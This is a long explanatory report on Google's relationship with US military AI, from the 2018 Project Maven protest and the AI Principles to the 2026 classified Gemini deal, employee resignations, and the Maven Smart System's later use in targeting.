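Defence officials had become more critical by November. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking US military officer, told a security forum in Halifax, Canada, that he had “a hard time” with companies that pursued the Chinese market but would not work with the US military. “We are the good guys,” he said. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* (2018) noted that he pointedly did not name Google. In December he called the companies' position “inexplicable”, according to Reuters' *Top U.S. general urges Google to work with military* (2018). In 2019, Task & Purpose quoted him describing Google's work in China as “more of a direct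 benefit to the Chinese military”.

Dunford was responding to more than Greene's decision. Google had also dropped out of the JEDI competition in October, and it had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China, which Pichai told Congress in December the company had no plans to launch. Work had argued mostly about lives, while Dunford, like the unnamed officials who called Google “unpatriotic”, argued about loyalty. Manson sees this as part of “a very deliberate effort” by the military and Congress to present defence work as the patriotic choice, and thinks friction with China did a lot to change technology executives' minds.

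### The ethics review

The Pentagon also tried to reassure engineers. In July 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), Defense Secretary Jim Mattis requested the work after the revolt at Google because the department feared more resistance of the same kind. The request came within weeks of the memo about hearts and minds, which fits this account.

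The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing ethical principles for military AI. It interviewed more than 100 people, held public listening sessions and ran two practical exercises, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). On 31 October 2019, its members unanimously approved five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" meant that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for the results. "Governable" meant, among other things, that a person or an automatic mechanism could switch off a system that began to behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted a set of principles based on these in February 2020.

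The Defense Department's AI principles apply both in and out of combat, and they do not forbid AI in weapons. They might have reassured an engineer who feared that the military would use AI carelessly, but they did much less to address the objection of the petition's signers, who did not want Google to build warfare technology at all.

It is less clear that Google's exit led to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon formally began to set up in late June 2018 to oversee its AI work. The Center for Public Integrity describes the centre as an attempt to soften engineers' opposition, but the Pentagon probably did not go from idea to formal start in under four weeks. Schmidt also later said that his board had played a small part in “suggesting and promoting” the centre, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The decision to begin with humanitarian work,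 such as search and rescue after natural disasters, looks more like a response to the protests.

Defence officials had been discussing whether to make it clearer to the military's weapons engineers that a 2012 policy did not ban autonomy in weapons. The dispute over Maven halted that discussion, at least temporarily, while the department's leaders sought the board's support. Joshua Marcuse, the official who managed the ethics review, did not expect the board to change the policy itself.

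Marcuse said that the Pentagon had to offer engineers "a meaningful, verifiable commitment" if it wanted them to choose to work with it. Outsiders would have struggled to verify such a commitment in Maven's case, because on 18 December 2018 the Pentagon exempted the project's infrastructure, technical and programme information from release under the Freedom of Information Act (Hershman, *Determination of the Chief Management Officer*, 2018). The exemption left engineers with little besides the Pentagon's own account of how the military was using their software, though there is no evidence that Google's departure prompted the exemption.

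## What the promise covered and what happened next

Google kept the most specific part of Greene's promise and did not renew its Maven contract, which expired in March 2019. But the Pentagon continued to use the software Google had supplied, and Google continued to rent out computing power for some of the work.

### The handover

According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven's operations in Afghanistan until the contract expired. The Maven team then kept using them, and a different company maintained them. Greene had ruled out only further contracts for Google, and the Pentagon was free to keep the algorithms it already had.

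In an early 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use Google's basic cloud computing service, without its AI products, for “some workloads”. The company would rent processors and storage from Google and decide what software to run on them. Walker also wrote that Google had approved the vendor in an internal ethics review. He did not explain which workloads he meant or how Google would be paid, and a Google spokesperson would only repeat parts of the email.

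The company that looked after Google's algorithms was almost certainly Xnor.ai, an AI startup. Kraus doesn't name the firm, but writes that Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. The Information reported the same of Xnor.ai, citing one person familiar with the matter. Apple is unlikely to have bought two Maven contractors at about the same time and ended the Maven work of both.

Xnor.ai was probably also Walker's unnamed vendor, though this is less certain. Walker and Kraus each describe a company that took over from Google in 2019, and they could easily mean the same one. But the Pentagon might have split the work among several firms, and none of these accounts links Xnor.ai to Google's cloud. If it was the same company, Xnor.ai's engineers may have kept Google's algorithms running on Google's servers after March 2019.

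Anyone who wanted Google to stop profiting from Maven still had reason to object. Walker also relied on a distinction between basic computing and AI that Peter Asaro had doubted Google could maintain when selling to the Pentagon.

### What the AI Principles ruled out

Greene's announcement had left unclear which contracts counted as similar to Maven. The AI Principles, published six days later, were the closest Google came to an official answer. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, lists four kinds of technology for which Google said it would not develop or deploy AI:

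- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else whose principal purpose or use is to “cause or directly facilitate injury to people”
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of “internationally accepted norms”
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google could still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. Kelleher complained that the wording did not make clear which weapons or whose norms Google meant.

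These rules may not have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in drone video is to find vehicles, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how much human judgment comes between the label and a strike. Watching a battlefield from the air is a normal part of war, so the surveillance rule would probably not have applied. The rule against overall harm had an exception when the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, which is roughly what Robert Work argued about Maven. A sympathetic reviewer could therefore have approved a renewal. Greene's refusal to seek one went further than the principles required, and the principles did not commit Google to refusing the next contract of the same kind.

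### JEDI and the return to Pentagon cloud work

On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. According to Fortune, Google withdrew because it wanted the Pentagon to split the contract among several companies instead of giving it all to one, and because it was not certain that the work would fit its AI Principles.

Google's objection to a single award was at least partly commercial, since it had little chance of beating Amazon and Microsoft for the whole contract. Its concern about the AI principles was also plausible, because the winner would have had to host a huge range of military work, some of which Google could not have foreseen when it signed.

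Google's later actions suggest that the terms mattered more. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it planned to divide among several suppliers. Google pursued the new contract that year and won a share in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, while its ban on AI for weapons was still in force. Splitting the contract may also have eased the ethical problem, since Google could leave a task that broke its rules to another supplier. But a general objection to supplying computing for combat would have applied to both contracts.

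This return did not break Greene's promise, at least on the narrow reading of "similar". It would still have disappointed the employees who wanted no further Pentagon contracts.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed the explicit weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI Principles in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing them. It justified the change in a company blog post, *Responsible AI*, by pointing to a “global competition taking place for AI leadership” in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape. It argued that democracies should lead AI development, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those values should work together. Google also cited what it had learned about AI's risks since 2018 and the common standards that had emerged.

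Google's stated reasons support cooperating with democratic governments, which the old principles already allowed. They are weaker as reasons for dropping a ban on weapons. To justify that, Google would have had to argue that democracies need its help with weapons in particular, or that a fixed ban was getting in the way of other useful work. Neither claim is absurd, but the stated reasons include neither.

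The revised principles call for human oversight and for AI that conforms to international law and human rights, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a BBC report on Google's military work. These conditions govern how people use a system, so a targeting tool could meet them if an officer approved each strike and the strikes were lawful. The 2018 text would have excluded many such tools regardless of who approved the strikes.

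In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The prototypes were meant to “improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making”, and the possible applications ranged from logistics to “warfighting”. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, so they show more clearly what the Pentagon could ask for than what Google delivered.

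Greene had defended Maven as a limited contract, and about 50 people at Google had worked on it. In December 2025, seven and a half years after she gave it up, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that ran on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google was now supplying AI to much of the US military. The platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million a day by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

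### The Gemini agreement of April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow Gemini on classified networks, which the military uses for sensitive work including mission planning and weapons targeting. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Most of what is known about its terms comes from a person who spoke to The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarised The Information's report.

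Under those terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for “any lawful government purpose”. The two sides agree that the Pentagon should not use the system for either autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without “appropriate human oversight and control”. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

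The clause on autonomous weapons is much weaker than the 2018 pledge. It allows such weapons if human oversight is "appropriate", and has no general restriction on weapons that people operate. It may also be unenforceable. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that if a technical safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Bullock said OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a firmer guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

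More than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai that Monday asking him to refuse the deal, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. The organisers said the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Their main argument was that Google's staff could not see what the military did with Gemini on a classified network, so they could not know whether it was respecting any limits. According to Quartz (2026), they argued that Google could be sure of having no part in any abuse only if it refused all classified work. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

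This demand was narrower than the one in 2018, when employees asked Google to renounce all warfare technology. It was also an argument about oversight that a supporter of military AI could accept. Google signed the deal the same day.

Walker answered staff in a memo on Tuesday. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and said Google's approach was in line with that of other major AI labs. He pointed out that governments could already use open-source AI on their own systems.

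That last point is true but does little to support Google's case, because the Pentagon was paying for Gemini in the expectation that it would be better than free software, or at least easier to use. Walker also did not answer the letter's central objection, that Google would be unable to check whether the Pentagon kept within the limits he had just described.

### The drone-swarm withdrawal

Google did turn down some weapons-related work in 2026. On 11 February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after its proposal had been among those that advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon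 AI deal*. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company wanted to focus on “initiatives where our models are most effective”.

The withdrawal is good evidence that Google's ethics reviews can still stop a military project, but weaker evidence that anything like the 2018 limit survives. Google had submitted a proposal for drone swarms, which would have been hard to reconcile with its old weapons exclusion. It also did not cite ethics publicly, so neither its employees nor the Pentagon could tell what rule it had applied or whether it would do so again.

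### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

The 2026 letter grew to around a thousand signatures by early May. The Maven petition had more than 4,000 when Greene made her announcement, and Google's workforce was smaller then. Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that employees had lost influence partly because layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had made it harder for them to organise. Companies also wanted to put money into AI, she said, and thought it might even replace engineers. She added that technology workers had never been well organised, because their employers had usually treated them well.

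She also thought Google had learned from Maven how to prevent another revolt. It had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. These shutdowns seem especially important because most employees had learned about Maven from a post on an internal network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the AI lab that builds Gemini, told Beatrice Nolan that many staff did not know about the new agreement because Google had never clearly announced it.

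Her explanation is plausible, but employees' weakness is only part of it. Refusing had also become riskier for Google. Maven was worth $15 million to Google by its sales team's account, and giving it up cost the company little at first. In 2026, however, the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused similar terms, and Google's managers could see that the same might happen to Google. OpenAI and xAI had accepted such terms, which made it harder for employees to argue that Google alone was crossing a line. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with classified-network agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

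Some employees resigned anyway. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who had spent months pressing for stronger restrictions, had left by July. In October Andreas Kirsch, another researcher there, left over similar concerns and told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grid efficiency, resigned later that month over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified deal. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force a reversal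 on gagging former staff.

That was a real concession about what former employees may say, but it did not limit what Google may sell. Google was still defending its position on public-sector contracts that October. It told the BBC that it reviewed them through a consistent process, which included compliance with its AI Principles and acceptable use policy, and that employees had safe ways to raise concerns.

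### Maven without Google

Google's exit did not stop Project Maven. Google's detection algorithms went to the firm that Apple later bought. Palantir, a data analytics company, had begun building a platform in 2018 to display Maven's detections alongside other data, similar to the "Google Earth for war" that Colonel Cukor had wanted from Google. Kraus describes how Palantir's prototype largely beat its rivals and became the Maven Smart System. Tom's Hardware was therefore only partly right when it wrote that Palantir took over the work.

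In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day. NATO acquired its own version in 2025. By May of that year, the system had more than 20,000 users, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon had by then raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion. In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a programme of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget.

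The early software only labeled video. With the 2026 version, a user can select a target the AI has detected, compare the weapons available nearby, order the strike and watch the result. In the first 24 hours of that year's war with Iran, the US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS called ten times what had been possible before. The figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were correct or how many civilians died.

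At most, the protesters can claim that losing Google may have slowed Maven down. Kraus calls the episode a major setback, and the programme lost a second supplier when Apple bought the firm maintaining Google's algorithms. But Maven spread to dozens of sites in the same year that Google's employees protested, and nobody has published an estimate of any delay.

Google could also return to Maven. The Maven Smart System has relied on Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as answering analysts' questions in plain language. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon, after its dispute with Anthropic, planned to move all classified AI work to other models by October 2026. CSIS named Google, OpenAI and SpaceX as companies with agreements to supply classified networks, but found it unclear which of their models, if any, Maven would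 use. If the Pentagon picks Gemini, Google will again supply AI to the programme Greene took it out of, under a contract that lets the military use that AI for targeting.
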